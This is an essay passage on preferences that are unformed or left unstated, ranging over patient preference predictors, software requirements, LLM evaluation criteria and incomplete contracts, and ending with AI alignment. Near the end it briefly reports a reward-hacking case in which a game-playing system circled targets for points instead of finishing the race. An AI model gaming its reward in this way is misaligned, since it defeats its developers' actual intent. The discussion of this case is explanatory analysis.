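*Predicting Elderly Outpatients’ Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time* (Houts, Smucker and colleagues, 2002) found that the most common answer among older outpatients predicted individual patients' preferences better than their proxies did. But the researchers had to revise this model after two years, because four of its 27 items no longer met the threshold for inclusion and five new ones did. Every change in the majority view was towards refusing treatment.

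More elaborate models consider who the patient is. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes Annette Rid and David Wendler's 2014 proposal for a "patient preference predictor". They would survey large numbers of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and treatment preferences, and use the correlations to estimate what an unconscious patient would choose.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working patient preference predictor to use machine learning, trained on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. Three models predicted whether a person would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographic data, another used what a hospital record would probably contain, and a third added information about personal preferences. The researchers tested each model on people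 whose answers were not in its training data. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners. This comparison is more informative than the percentage because the models and the partners predicted the same people's answers to the same question.

### Predicting from the patient's own words

Critics object that predicting a patient's wishes from other people's answers doesn't respect her, even if the prediction is correct. She may have had her own reasons for refusing CPR, and a prediction based on her age and religion leaves them out. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, therefore defend a "personalised" predictor, or P4. They propose fine-tuning a large language model on material by or about the patient, so that it could answer as she would have. They have not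 yet finished and tested a detailed prototype.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a model for predicting a patient's preferences is unnecessary if she left clear evidence of what she wanted, because her family can read it themselves, and unhelpful if she didn't, because the model has no personal evidence to use. This overlooks the cases in between. Twenty years of emails may contain dozens of remarks about hospitals, dependence and a grandmother's death, none of them decisive, and no relative will read all those emails in an afternoon. Whether a model can combine such remarks into a good prediction is an empirical question.

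Results so far are mixed. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could learn a person's moral preferences about allocating kidneys from 20 of that person's decisions. Including these examples in the prompt brought little or no systematic improvement. The examples did contain useful information, because a small neural network trained on the same 20 predicted 82% of choices when people had to pick a patient. Earp and colleagues want to train the language model on the patient's material instead of only prompting it, which may work better. Newer models may also learn more from a prompt.

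Earp and colleagues also accept that a language model's answer can change with irrelevant features of the prompt, such as politeness or word choice. They reply that people have the same weakness. That is true, but a hospital could still get different predictions for the same patient depending on who typed the question, just as the contents of a living will depend on who drew up the form. Testing many wordings and combining the answers would make the prediction steadier, though not necessarily more accurate.

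AI surrogates could also treat some patients unfairly. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often contain little about what marginalized patients want. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust, so a model could wrongly infer that a patient who distrusts hospitals wants to be resuscitated.

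In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced proxies supported predictors. The other five would not use one because they chose what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen. A major theme of the interviews was that proxies should decide how to use predictors, and some feared that hospitals would use a prediction to deny expensive care. Earlier research had found strong support for predictors among patients too. Patients' support is compatible with the SUPPORT and HELP results if patients want their family to see a prediction and then decide for themselves.

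### Scoring a prediction when the answer was constructed

A predictor's accuracy is the share of cases in which it matches what people said. *Patient preference predictors revisited* describes the hope behind the field as getting closer to patients' "true, albeit often unknown" preferences. But if some patients had no preference until a researcher asked, accuracy partly measures how well the predictor predicts their reactions to a questionnaire.

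The design of a questionnaire can greatly affect how accurately someone seems to predict patients' choices. In the 2013 trial of living wills with pre-ticked boxes, always predicting "comfort care" would have been right for 77% of patients when comfort care was already ticked, 61% when nothing was ticked, and 43% when life extension was ticked.

Wavering also limits how high any score can go. If wavering alone explains why patients in the living-will studies repeated only 71% of their answers, they may all have given their usual answer about 82% of the time, and a model that knew every patient's leaning would be right equally often. But if 42% never wavered and the rest answered at random, the best possible model would be right about everyone in the first group and half of the second:

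0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.71

By that standard, the Swiss model's 70.6% would be almost perfect, and proxies' 68% would be close behind. The true limit is probably higher, because some of those patients really had changed their minds between interviews, whereas a proxy usually guesses at about the time the patient answers. To find the limit, researchers would have to ask each participant the same questions twice. Earp and colleagues cite a study outside medicine in which researchers did something like this. They gave a language model interviews with individual people, then compared the accuracy of its predictions with how consistently those people repeated their own answers two weeks later.

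Steady answers can still be poor guides to what someone wants. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2024) used the Swiss part of the same European survey and found that people who overestimated how often CPR works were more likely to want it. Raoul Sutter, an intensive care doctor in Basel, notes that older Swiss adults have also asked for CPR while refusing mechanical ventilation, which patients often need after CPR. A model that reproduces such answers is scored as fully accurate, even though a patient who knew the facts might have answered differently.

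*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, has people work through scenarios with a language model while they can still make their own decisions. The program suggests a treatment, shows which of their values led to the suggestion, and points out where their answers conflict. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. The program may be valuable for helping people form preferences, but this figure would overstate how well it predicts them if participants saw the suggestion before they answered, since the suggestion could act as an anchor.

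Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance that an unconscious woman would want a ventilator. Perhaps half the people like her firmly want one and the other half firmly refuse. She then probably had a view that the model can't detect, and her daughter may know what it was. Or perhaps nearly everyone like her wavers, and her answer would have depended on how the doctor phrased the question. In that case, the daughter can't find out what her mother would have chosen, however well she knew her. If her mother gave her leeway, the daughter still has the authority to decide, but she will need other grounds, such as how much pain the treatment would cause.

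## Software requirements that users cannot state until they see the product

Software customers can tell a team whether it guessed right about what they wanted, whereas a patient in a coma can't tell her daughter. The customers say what they want, the team builds it, and some months later they try the result and find out whether they like it.

Requirements elicitation means finding out what a system must do before anyone builds it, usually by interviewing future users and watching them work. The team records what it learns as requirements and turns them into a specification detailed enough for a programmer to follow. Suppose the manager's employer orders a program for booking flights. In her interview, she asks to see every available flight. When the team delivers a screen listing 340 flights, she realizes she wanted to see four good ones.

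A software specification resembles a set of permissions. Feather (1984), in *Specification and Transformation*, calls it a contract between the person who specifies a system and the person who implements it. He describes a formal language, Gist, that can express constraints such as "never send the same person more than one copy of a message". A principal could give an AI agent the same rule.

### How building a system changes the specification

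Mills (1980), in *The management of software engineering*, lists producing programs that meet their specifications as one of the field's primary objectives. William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982) that the customer cannot settle the specification before the programmers start, although that objective suggests this order. Sometimes the available technology forces a change to the specification. For example, a programmer who stores a list in a fixed block of memory gives it a maximum length that the customer never asked for. At other times, the technology prompts an addition. If the programmer of a text editor reuses an existing search routine that handles wildcards, the customer may decide she wants wildcards too.

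Their main example is a machine that sorts packages. A scanner at the top reads each package's destination, and the package then slides down a series of pipes joined by two-position switches until it drops into a bin. The obvious requirement is that every package reach the right bin. But packages slide at different speeds, so one can catch up with another bound for a different bin. The switch then has no time to flip between them, and one ends up in the wrong bin. Releasing packages further apart makes this rarer but slows the machine down. The customer now has to say how slow the machine may be and what it should do about a stray package, and neither question arose when she asked for every package to reach its bin.

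She may well have firm views on both questions, in which case her original requirement was just incomplete. The wildcards are different because a user who has never seen a wildcard search can't ask for one. We can still ask whether she already wanted it in some sense, as Simonson asked about phones that nobody has invented yet.

Feather, who worked in the same research group, also reports that trying to implement a specification can suggest changes to it. He thinks people can narrow the gap between what they intend and what a formal text expresses, but never close it. However, people can find some errors without implementing the specification. Swartout wrote a program that paraphrased Gist specifications in English, and even experienced Gist users found that it helped them locate errors. These users probably knew what they wanted but had specified something else.

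Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in 1986 that clients do not know what they want, usually don't know which questions they need to answer, and have almost never thought about the problem in enough detail. He concluded that nobody can specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. The software engineer Barry Boehm used the phrase "I'll know it when I see it" for requirements that often emerge only after users have seen a model or prototype and commented on it (Nuseibeh, 2001, *Weaving together requirements and architecture*).

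People also say "I'll know it when I see it" about things they already know. A woman who can't describe the exact green of her stolen bicycle will still recognize it immediately, because she already knew the colour. So a user who rejects a finished screen may see that it doesn't match what she wanted all along, or she may be deciding what she wants for the first time.

### Specifying against prototyping

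In 1984, Boehm, Terence Gray and Thomas Seewaldt published an experiment in which seven student teams at the University of California, Los Angeles, built the same program, an interactive tool for estimating software project costs. Four teams wrote a specification first, and the other three started with a prototype, a rough working version that people can try out.

The finished programs performed about equally well, but the prototyping teams wrote about 40% less code and needed about 45% less effort. The prototyping teams' programs were also easier to learn and use. The specifying teams' programs did somewhat more and handled errors better, and their designs were more coherent and easier to integrate.

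Seven teams is a very small sample. They can be divided into a group of three and a group of four in 35 ways, so even if all three prototyping teams had beaten all four of the others on some measure, luck alone would produce that result one time in 35. The choice of program also matters. The tool applied formulas from a cost model that Boehm had already published, so the calculations were settled in advance, but the teams still had to design the screens and commands. It therefore makes sense that prototypes helped most with ease of use.

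We also can't tell from the experiment whether prototypes helped by showing users something. Berry and Wing (1984) point out that under both methods, the final implementation is the second time someone has thought carefully about the problem. They suggest that this may matter more than whether the first attempt was a document or a prototype. If they are right, a team that built a prototype and never showed it to a user would get much of the benefit.

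Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995) report that most writers accepted the experiment's main conclusion, that different situations call for different mixtures of specifications and prototypes. Few of them explained how to choose the mixture. Better experiments are rare because they require several teams to build the same product, and few companies would pay for seven versions of it.

### Customers who were misheard and customers who didn't know

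Surveys cover many more projects, although they rely on people's opinions of what went wrong. Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, analysed answers from 228 companies in 10 countries. One person at each company, or at each autonomous unit of a large one, picked the five most critical problems from a list of 21 and said which had caused projects to fail. These four came up most often:

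| Problem | Companies citing it | Share of those blaming it for project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 48% | 39% |
| Poor communication between team and customer | 41% | 48% |
| Moving targets (changing goals, processes or requirements) | 33% | 51% |
| Requirements too abstract | 33% | 37% |

A hidden requirement could be one that the customer never mentioned or one that the customer hadn't thought of yet. The causes that respondents described in their own words help a little to distinguish the two. Thirty companies (13%) blamed poor communication with the customer, and 20 (9%) said that customers did not know what they wanted. Respondents cited lack of time and inexperienced staff more often, at 18% each.

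The explanations for moving targets are the most useful, because they separate customers whose circumstances changed from customers who had never made up their minds. Of the 61 causes respondents gave, about 15% were changing business needs, 10% were volatile industries, and about 13% were customers who did not know what they wanted. By these accounts, undecided customers are part of the problem, but a smaller part than changes in the business.

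However, the respondents may have misjudged their customers. A developer who asks poor questions will also conclude that the customer doesn't know what he wants. One respondent complained that "Customers have no time to explain what they actually need", which suggests that those customers did know. Another said that some stakeholders always join late and "come up with new things". This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind, because the customer is an organization and a different person is now speaking for it.

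Among large companies, 8 of the 39 that used agile methods (working in short cycles and adjusting plans along the way) mentioned customers who did not know what they wanted, compared with 1 of the 30 that planned everything in advance. Perhaps frequent releases reveal how little customers have decided, or perhaps companies with undecided customers choose agile methods. The difference could also be due to chance, since the survey allows dozens of such comparisons.

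A team can distinguish some of these cases by reading the written requirements back to the customer. If she objects, the team misheard her. If she approves them but later rejects a program that satisfies them, better listening would not have helped. She may have failed to picture what the words meant, as with the 340 flights, or she may have had no view until she saw the screen. To find out which, the team could randomly split users into two groups, show each group a different version, and then ask everyone to choose between the two. If most people prefer the version they saw first, the team is shaping their preferences by what it shows them, as well as discovering them.

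### Criteria drift

Developers who build products on large language models have a new version of this problem, because they need to specify what counts as a good answer. They can't read thousands of outputs, so they write automatic tests or have another model grade them, and both methods need criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, turns them into tests, and asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad. It then keeps the tests that agree best with those marks.

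Nine experienced developers tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Nearly all worked on the researchers' example task, in which a model had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe them. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

Five of the nine developers both wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output and reinterpreted the criteria they already had. For example, two developers at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns.

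A developer who adds a criterion may only be writing down an objection they had all along. The move from "all" to "most" is harder to explain this way, because the developers lowered their standard towards what the model was already producing. Similarly, a manager who reviews a month of bookings, nearly all with stopovers, might decide that stopovers are acceptable. Seeing examples helps her understand what her rule means, but it can also get her used to mistakes.

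The "no hashtags" criterion went wrong for a different reason. All nine developers wanted it, but they didn't all mean the same thing. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to write "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same test, which looked for the "#" character and so suited only the second developer. This was partly a failure of communication, but a better question at the start might not have helped, because the first developer could state the criterion precisely only after grading several outputs.

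Some developers also resisted drift. One said twice that they had marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. As in Ariely's experiments, people can give consistent answers by following an early judgment that they no longer have much reason to defend.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time. They compare their developers to judges, whose standards keep developing with new cases, and to teachers, who often revise a marking scheme after seeing students' common errors. The study is too short to support much of a conclusion about this. The developers were also grading a task that most of them had not chosen and whose results they would never use, so they had little reason to hold firm views. Someone who has checked the same company's invoices for ten years may change their criteria very little. A longer study could give some graders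 mostly good outputs and others mostly bad ones, then have them all grade the same few hundred and check whether their criteria become similar.

The developers advised looking at examples early. Two of them graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found it very useful. Another, who had not done this, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

### AI tools that ask questions and build prototypes

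Eight of the nine developers were pleasantly surprised by how well EvalGen's suggested criteria matched what they wanted. One said the suggestions helped with writer's block. People often find it easier to recognize a good criterion than to think of one. But the suggestions are also defaults, so some developers may have adopted them as their own. Developers usually deleted a few and added one or two, which is reassuring because changing a default takes some thought.

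AI tools can also conduct part of the interview. In 2025, Yuchen Shen, Anmol Singhal and Travis Breaux had the language model GPT-4o write follow-up questions for requirements interviews. Its questions were no worse than those written by people in clarity, relevance and informativeness, and they were better when the researchers told the model which mistakes interviewers commonly make. Such questions should leave fewer of the requirements that customers already know about unmentioned. The study is weaker evidence that they help with requirements customers have not yet formed, because a customer may answer a clear and relevant question and then change her mind when she sees the product.

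Prototypes are more promising for that problem. A language model can now turn a description of a simple program into a working version in minutes, so a team can show the manager three booking screens instead of asking her to imagine one. But the model has to fill in whatever the description leaves out. If it sorts flights by price and the manager doesn't object, her team can't tell whether she wanted that order or didn't notice it. A quick demonstration is also unlikely to include an airline's server failing halfway through a payment. The specifying teams of 1984 did better at handling errors, and building prototypes faster does not remove that advantage.

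### Where early specifications work well

Nuseibeh thinks most projects rightly work on requirements and design at the same time, but he makes an exception for well-defined problem domains and strict contractual procedures. Jackson, in *Problem Analysis and Structure*, gives a formula that helps explain why a well-defined domain makes a difference:

machine specification ∧ domain properties ⇒ requirement

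The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "guarantees", so the formula means that if the machine behaves as specified and the world around it behaves as described, the customer gets what she wants. For example, she may require that a lift's doors open only when the lift is standing at a floor. Engineers know that the sensor at each floor is on only when the lift is within six inches of its proper position, and that the lift stays still when the motor is off and the brake is on. They can therefore specify that the controller should open the doors only when the sensor and brake are on and the motor is off.

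This works because engineers can measure how lifts behave before anyone writes the program, and because passengers already know, without seeing a prototype, that they don't want the doors to open between floors.

Users and operators are less predictable than lifts. Jackson classes them as "biddable", meaning that a designer can tell them what to do but can't make them do it. Pilots almost always follow instructions, partly because investigators look closely at any failure to do so that leads to an accident. Cash machine customers don't read a manual, so the designers have to allow for anything a person could physically do to the machine. Those designers only need to predict how customers might behave, whereas the designers of a booking screen also need to know what users will like.

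Specifying a system early can take a lot of work. For the 777 airliner, Boeing wrote a separate specification for each of the plane's systems. The simplest ran to about 100 pages and the most complex to more than 10,000. Boeing used these documents as the basis for continuing discussions with suppliers and did not treat them as final. But a review board had to approve every change, so engineers could check how it would affect the other systems.

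A specification can have gaps even when the physics is well understood. In 1993, an Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a strong wind. Its software kept some of the braking systems off until sensors in the landing gear showed that the plane was on the ground. Because the plane touched down lightly on one side and its wheels slid on the water, the sensors took about nine seconds to register the landing. The plane ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The software had followed its specification, but the specification was wrong about how a landing plane behaves. Everyone wanted the plane to brake, so engineers could correct the error without asking anyone what they preferred.

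Most programs have requirements of both kinds. The manager can say before anyone builds her booking program that it must never charge her card twice for one ticket. To write a rule about stopovers, she would do better to look at sample bookings first. Seeing good and bad bookings, both with and without stopovers, would help keep her from just getting used to whatever the program does most often.

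## Statutes and employment contracts written for unforeseen cases

A software team can show its customer a rough version and rewrite the specification if she dislikes it. A legislature can rarely test a statute this way, and difficult cases often arise after the people who wrote it have left office. Employers who hire someone for five years know just as little about what they will want done. Lawyers and economists have studied this problem for longer than programmers have. They ask how to write better instructions, but also when to make each decision and who should make it.

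### No vehicles in the park

In a 1957 lecture, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. He said the rule plainly covers a car, but asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes.

Hart returned to the example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. He says that general words have an "open texture", meaning that they clearly fit some cases, but in others there are reasons both for and against applying them and no convention that settles the question. Rules of interpretation can reduce this doubt but not remove it, because they also consist of general words.

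Hart thinks a perfect vocabulary would not solve the problem, because legislators have two handicaps. The first is "relative ignorance of fact", meaning they can't foresee every combination of circumstances. The second is "relative indeterminacy of aim". When they banned vehicles, they had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind and decided that quiet mattered more than letting those in. They did not decide whether quiet also matters more than the pleasure of a child in an electric toy car, because nobody had thought of one. When such a case arises, someone has to choose between the two interests, and that choice makes the original aim more definite.

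So Hart thinks the legislators settle that part of their aim only when the case arises, and that until then they have no answer in mind for a judge to discover. This resembles Slovic's later claim about constructed preferences but is milder. Hart traces the unsettled aim to the failure to foresee the case, which suggests that the legislators could have decided about toy cars if someone had mentioned them during the debate. He doesn't discuss whether they would have decided differently if a parent had raised the subject rather than a neighbour complaining about noise.

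In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Lon Fuller (1958) attacked the other half of Hart's view, that some cases are clear. He asked whether the rule would forbid local patriots from putting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller wanted to show that the words of a rule can never settle a case by themselves. The truck is certainly a vehicle, just as the €390 flight with a night on a bench in Madrid was certainly within the manager's price limit. In both cases the words give one answer and the purpose behind them suggests another. That is a reason to let someone depart from the words, but the words still settle most cases, such as whether buses are allowed in the park, without anyone having to think about the rule's purpose.

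Hart also explains why some subjects suit rules better than others. Killing can happen in countless ways, but very few circumstances change what we think of it, and we can list most of them, such as self-defence. A legislature can therefore ban it without prejudging much. Carelessness is harder to define in advance because the burden of taking a precaution depends on the situation. Stopping to look both ways before a junction is almost no burden, unless the driver has a passenger who is bleeding to death. Since we can't foresee these burdens, we can't say beforehand how much we are willing to give up for safety, so the law requires "reasonable" care and leaves courts to decide what is reasonable in each case.

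The rule about which side of the road to drive on is a third kind of case. People don't need a prior preference for left or right, because they just want everyone to keep to the same side. Similarly, a principal who has no view can write a good rule if she only needs predictability. The manager may not care which of two colleagues approves her expenses, so long as her assistant always asks the same one.

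### Fixing the content early or late

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyzes the choice between rules and standards by comparing their costs. A rule's content is set before people act, whereas a court or official decides what a standard requires when judging what they did. "Do not drive faster than 90 km/h" is a rule, and "do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard. Rules usually take more work to create because someone has to investigate the question first. Standards take more work to use because people have to guess what they require and judges have to decide.

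Suppose the manager's company has to decide when it will pay for a taxi from the airport. It can write a rule ("after 10 PM, or if the train takes over 90 minutes") or a standard ("when reasonable"). Studying the routes and drafting the rule costs €3,000 in staff time, while agreeing on the standard costs €200. Checking a claim costs €2 under the rule and €16 under the standard. Each wrong decision costs €50 in complaints and wasted fares. The rule gives the wrong answer for 10% of claims, such as one from a traveller who lands at noon with a broken ankle, and this adds an average of €5 per claim. The standard goes wrong for 2%, which adds €1. For n claims, the total costs are

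Rule: 3,000 + (2 + 5)n = 3,000 + 7n

Standard: 200 + (16 + 1)n = 200 + 17n

The two are equal at 280 claims:

| Claims | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | €3,350 | €1,050 |
| 280 | €4,960 | €4,960 |
| 1,000 | €10,000 | €17,200 |

The claims also have to resemble one another. If the company's journeys were so varied that the rule gave the wrong result 40% of the time, mistakes would cost €20 per claim instead of €5. Each claim would then cost €22 under the rule and €17 under the standard, so the company would never recover the cost of drafting the rule. It could add exceptions for injuries, heavy luggage and strikes, but each one would raise the drafting cost. Kaplow separates how detailed a law should be from when to fix its content, because a rule written in advance may lead to many mistakes because it is crude rather than because it was written early.

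A standard can also turn into a set of rules. Once a clerk has paid for a taxi for someone with a broken ankle, other clerks can follow that decision. Hart notes that courts do something very like making rules when they treat their decisions as precedents.

This comparison works well for ignorance of fact, such as how long the trains take, which the company can find out either all at once in January or claim by claim. It works less well if the company has never decided how much its employees' comfort is worth. Spending another €3,000 on research won't uncover an aim that nobody has. Whoever drafts the rule will have to choose one, and Hart warns that this settles questions "in advance, but also in the dark". A clerk who decides later may be harsh in the week of a lecture about costs, but will at least know about the ankle.

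### Hiring someone before knowing what for

Employment contracts deliberately leave much unspecified. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), the economist Herbert Simon compared them with sales contracts. Under a sales contract, a worker promises a particular piece of work for a price, whereas an employee accepts a wage and lets the employer choose his tasks later, within limits. Simon designed his model to determine when an employment contract is better and how wide those limits should be.

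Suppose the manager wants to hire someone for one day next month. He could sort the archive or build a stand for a trade fair. Each job will turn out to be worth either €300 or €100 to her, with equal and independent chances, and she will know which on the morning itself. If she names one job now, she can expect €200 of value. If she waits and picks the better one, she gets €300 unless both turn out to be worth only €100, which happens a quarter of the time:

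0.75 × €300 + 0.25 × €100 = €250

Waiting to choose the worker's job is worth €50 to the employer. If the worker hardly minds which job he does, and wants only €20 more to accept not knowing in advance, both can gain from leaving the choice open.

Adding a third job with the same odds, clearing the gutters on the roof, raises the expected value to €275, a further gain of €25. She would need the roof work only if it was worth €300 and the other two jobs were worth €100, which happens one time in eight. If the worker would want €240 extra to climb a ladder, he needs 240 ÷ 8 = €30 more in his wage to accept that risk. This is more than the €25 she gains, so they should leave gutters out of the contract. If he would do it for €80 extra, he needs only €10 more in his wage, and they should include it. He also has to trust her not to send him up there for convenience, because once they have fixed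 the wage, she pays nothing extra for roof work.

The calculation applies whether the manager is waiting for news about the trade fair or hasn't yet made up her mind about it. To leave the choice between the archive and the stand open in January, she needs to know only that waiting will probably help her choose and that the worker would accept any of the likely choices.

Under an employment contract, the worker accepts what the employer later decides, within certain limits. When a principal delegates, the agent often makes the later choice instead. A patient who gives her daughter leeway, for example, accepts whatever the daughter decides within certain limits. The same reasoning suggests giving an agent freedom to choose among options the principal would find about equally acceptable, and withholding it where a choice that helps the task slightly could leave the principal much worse off.

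### Who decides when the contract has no answer

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each side must do, and what it will receive, in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, list the usual reasons why real contracts are incomplete. People can't think of everything, drafting takes effort, and a court may be unable to check whether some condition was met. Sometimes the parties plan to renegotiate once they learn more, or they rely on a judge to fill the gap. Even a contract that looks complete may not be. Someone who agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday presumably doesn't mean to pay if the peas are rotten.

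If a contract can't cover everything, the parties can still agree on who decides the rest. The economists Oliver Hart, Sanford Grossman and John Moore developed this idea. In their theory, owning an asset means having the right to decide how to use it wherever the contract has no answer. That right should go to the side whose efforts matter more but can't be written into the contract. For example, if a taxi earns more mainly because its driver looks after it well, the driver should own it. If the taxi company owned it, he would repair it less, because he would worry that the company might give the car to someone else after he had spent his weekends working on it.

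Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. For example, a patient with a living will has the formal authority to refuse a treatment, but a doctor who never sees the will, or thinks it doesn't apply yet, has much of the real authority.

Their model also shows that a principal who keeps control can make an agent less useful. Suppose the manager's assistant values the effort of searching for a good flight at €10, and the satisfaction of having her take the flight he found at €25. If she overrules him 20% of the time, he can expect €20 of satisfaction, so he searches. If she checks the fares herself and overrules him 70% of the time, he can expect only €7.50, so he stops looking and waits for instructions. She might do better by staying uninformed, since she would then have little reason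 to interfere. This assumes that he cares about getting his way, and it ignores cases in which her knowledge would have prevented a serious mistake.

Contracts that reward only what is easy to measure also create bad incentives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's example of teachers, who may neglect creative problem-solving if their pay depends on test scores, so a fixed salary can be better. If the manager paid her assistant a bonus for every euro he saved, he would probably make her spend more nights in Madrid to save money.

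### Contracts about payoffs instead of events

Some economists doubt that unforeseen events are the problem. Dekel et al. (1998) give the example of choosing a route to work. Nobody thinks of everything that could matter, such as roadworks, ambulances and petrol stops, but a driver with a good estimate of how long each route takes doesn't need to.

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, apply similar reasoning to contracts. They prove what they call an irrelevance theorem, which states that, under certain conditions, parties who can't describe future events can reach the same results as parties who can, as long as they can estimate the probabilities of their payoffs (how good or bad the outcomes will be for them). The parties agree on the payoffs beforehand and fill in the physical details later.

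In their simplest example, a contract can get a buyer the good she will need even though neither she nor the seller can describe it at signing. Both know that the right good will be worth €500 to her and cost him €300 to make, and that any other good will be worthless to her. When the time comes, the seller describes a good, and the buyer either accepts it and pays €500 or rejects it and pays nothing. She would reject a wrong good, but she breaks even by accepting the right one, which earns him €200. They can share the profit through a payment at signing, say €100 from him to her.

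One difficulty is that the buyer could reject the right good and then offer the seller €320 for it. Maskin and Tirole first assume that the parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate, then show that the result can still hold with renegotiation if people dislike risk. They also give cases in which unforeseen details matter. Suppose a hard-working employee produces blue widgets and a lazy one produces red widgets. Nobody cares about the colour, but a contract that pays for blue widgets would reliably reward effort. The parties can write that contract only if they think of the colour beforehand. Maskin repeats in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that the failure to describe events can matter when the theorem's conditions don't hold.

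Constructed preferences are a more basic problem for the theorem, because it requires people to know what outcomes would be worth to them. The theorem can allow for a change of mind. If the manager thinks there is a 60% chance that she will value the right to cancel at €80 in March and a 40% chance that she will value it at €20, she can treat her future taste as one more uncertain event. But if in March she would pay €55 for the right under one wording and refuse under another, she would have to predict the wording to predict her payoff. In the buyer's contract, the seller chooses the wording, because he describes the good.

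The more general version of the contract has a more serious problem. One party has to state what each possible action is worth to him, and the other can challenge any figure it thinks is false. One type of challenge offers him a choice between the action and a sum slightly above or below his figure. If he said the action was worth 550 and then takes 500 instead, this counts as proof that he exaggerated, and he pays a large fine. An honest person with consistent preferences would pass this test. But the student who priced the long shot at 550 points might be honest and still be fined for lying, because people who overprice a bet in this way tend to prefer the money when they have the choice.

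So unforeseen events weaken the theorem much less than unformed preferences do. Companies come closer to meeting its requirements than patients or travellers do, because a company can state many of its payoffs as profits. People also learned to avoid preference reversals in some laboratory markets with harsh penalties for reversals. Maskin and Tirole do not claim that their contracts are realistic. They see the result as a reason to develop a theory in which people are less than perfectly rational, and admit that economists had made little progress on one.

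Oliver Hart and John Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to put the idea of incomplete contracts on a rigorous basis. They later drew on psychology for a 2008 theory, summarized in a supplement to a textbook from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku, that a contract acts as a reference point for what each side feels entitled to. A seller who thinks the price is unfairly low may deliberately supply worse goods. A fixed price can then be better than one that varies with events, because it gives the parties less to feel cheated about. If the theory is right, a contract's terms help create some of the preferences the parties will have when they carry it out. The supplement reports that Hart found experimental evidence for this tendency.

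### Fixed prohibitions and judgement in AI models

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare contracts with reward functions, the scoring rules that developers use to train some AI systems. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets and collect points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such mistakes in designing rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete.

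Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human mover whose contract didn't mention vases either would walk around it, because she knows that courts, future employers and her own conscience would treat breaking it as a violation of the deal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some way of consulting norms outside their instructions. A fixed list of norms would not be enough, because the right action depends on details such as whether the boxes contain equipment that a trauma patient urgently needs, or whether the vase is sacred to that patient.

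Shared norms can fill a gap even when the principal has no preference of her own, so they are useful for cases she never considered. They help less with personal choices. Almost everyone agrees about vases, but no custom determines whether the manager should pay €55 for the right to cancel.

AI companies now publish long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes considerations for its model Claude to weigh, so that Claude can act well in unforeseen situations that rules don't cover. Anthropic compares this approach to trusting experienced professionals instead of giving them rigid checklists. The document also includes a few "hard constraints" that Claude should never break, such as never providing meaningful assistance with bioweapons attacks (Fortune, 2026).

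Anthropic says firm rules make most sense when errors would be so severe that people need to predict and check what the model does, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment to manipulate it. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage in which the company also worries that its attempt to give Claude good values may fail. A prohibition that doesn't depend on those values gives some protection if the attempt fails.

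Kaplow's comparison helps explain both halves of this approach. If a model can judge a taxi claim for €1 instead of €16, and makes as few mistakes as the clerk, the standard costs €2 per claim and the rule, at €7 per claim, never becomes cheaper. If the model gets 30% of claims wrong, the standard costs €16 per claim, and the rule is cheaper after about 311 claims. AI makes judgement cheaper, so the case for standards depends more on whether the judgement is good.

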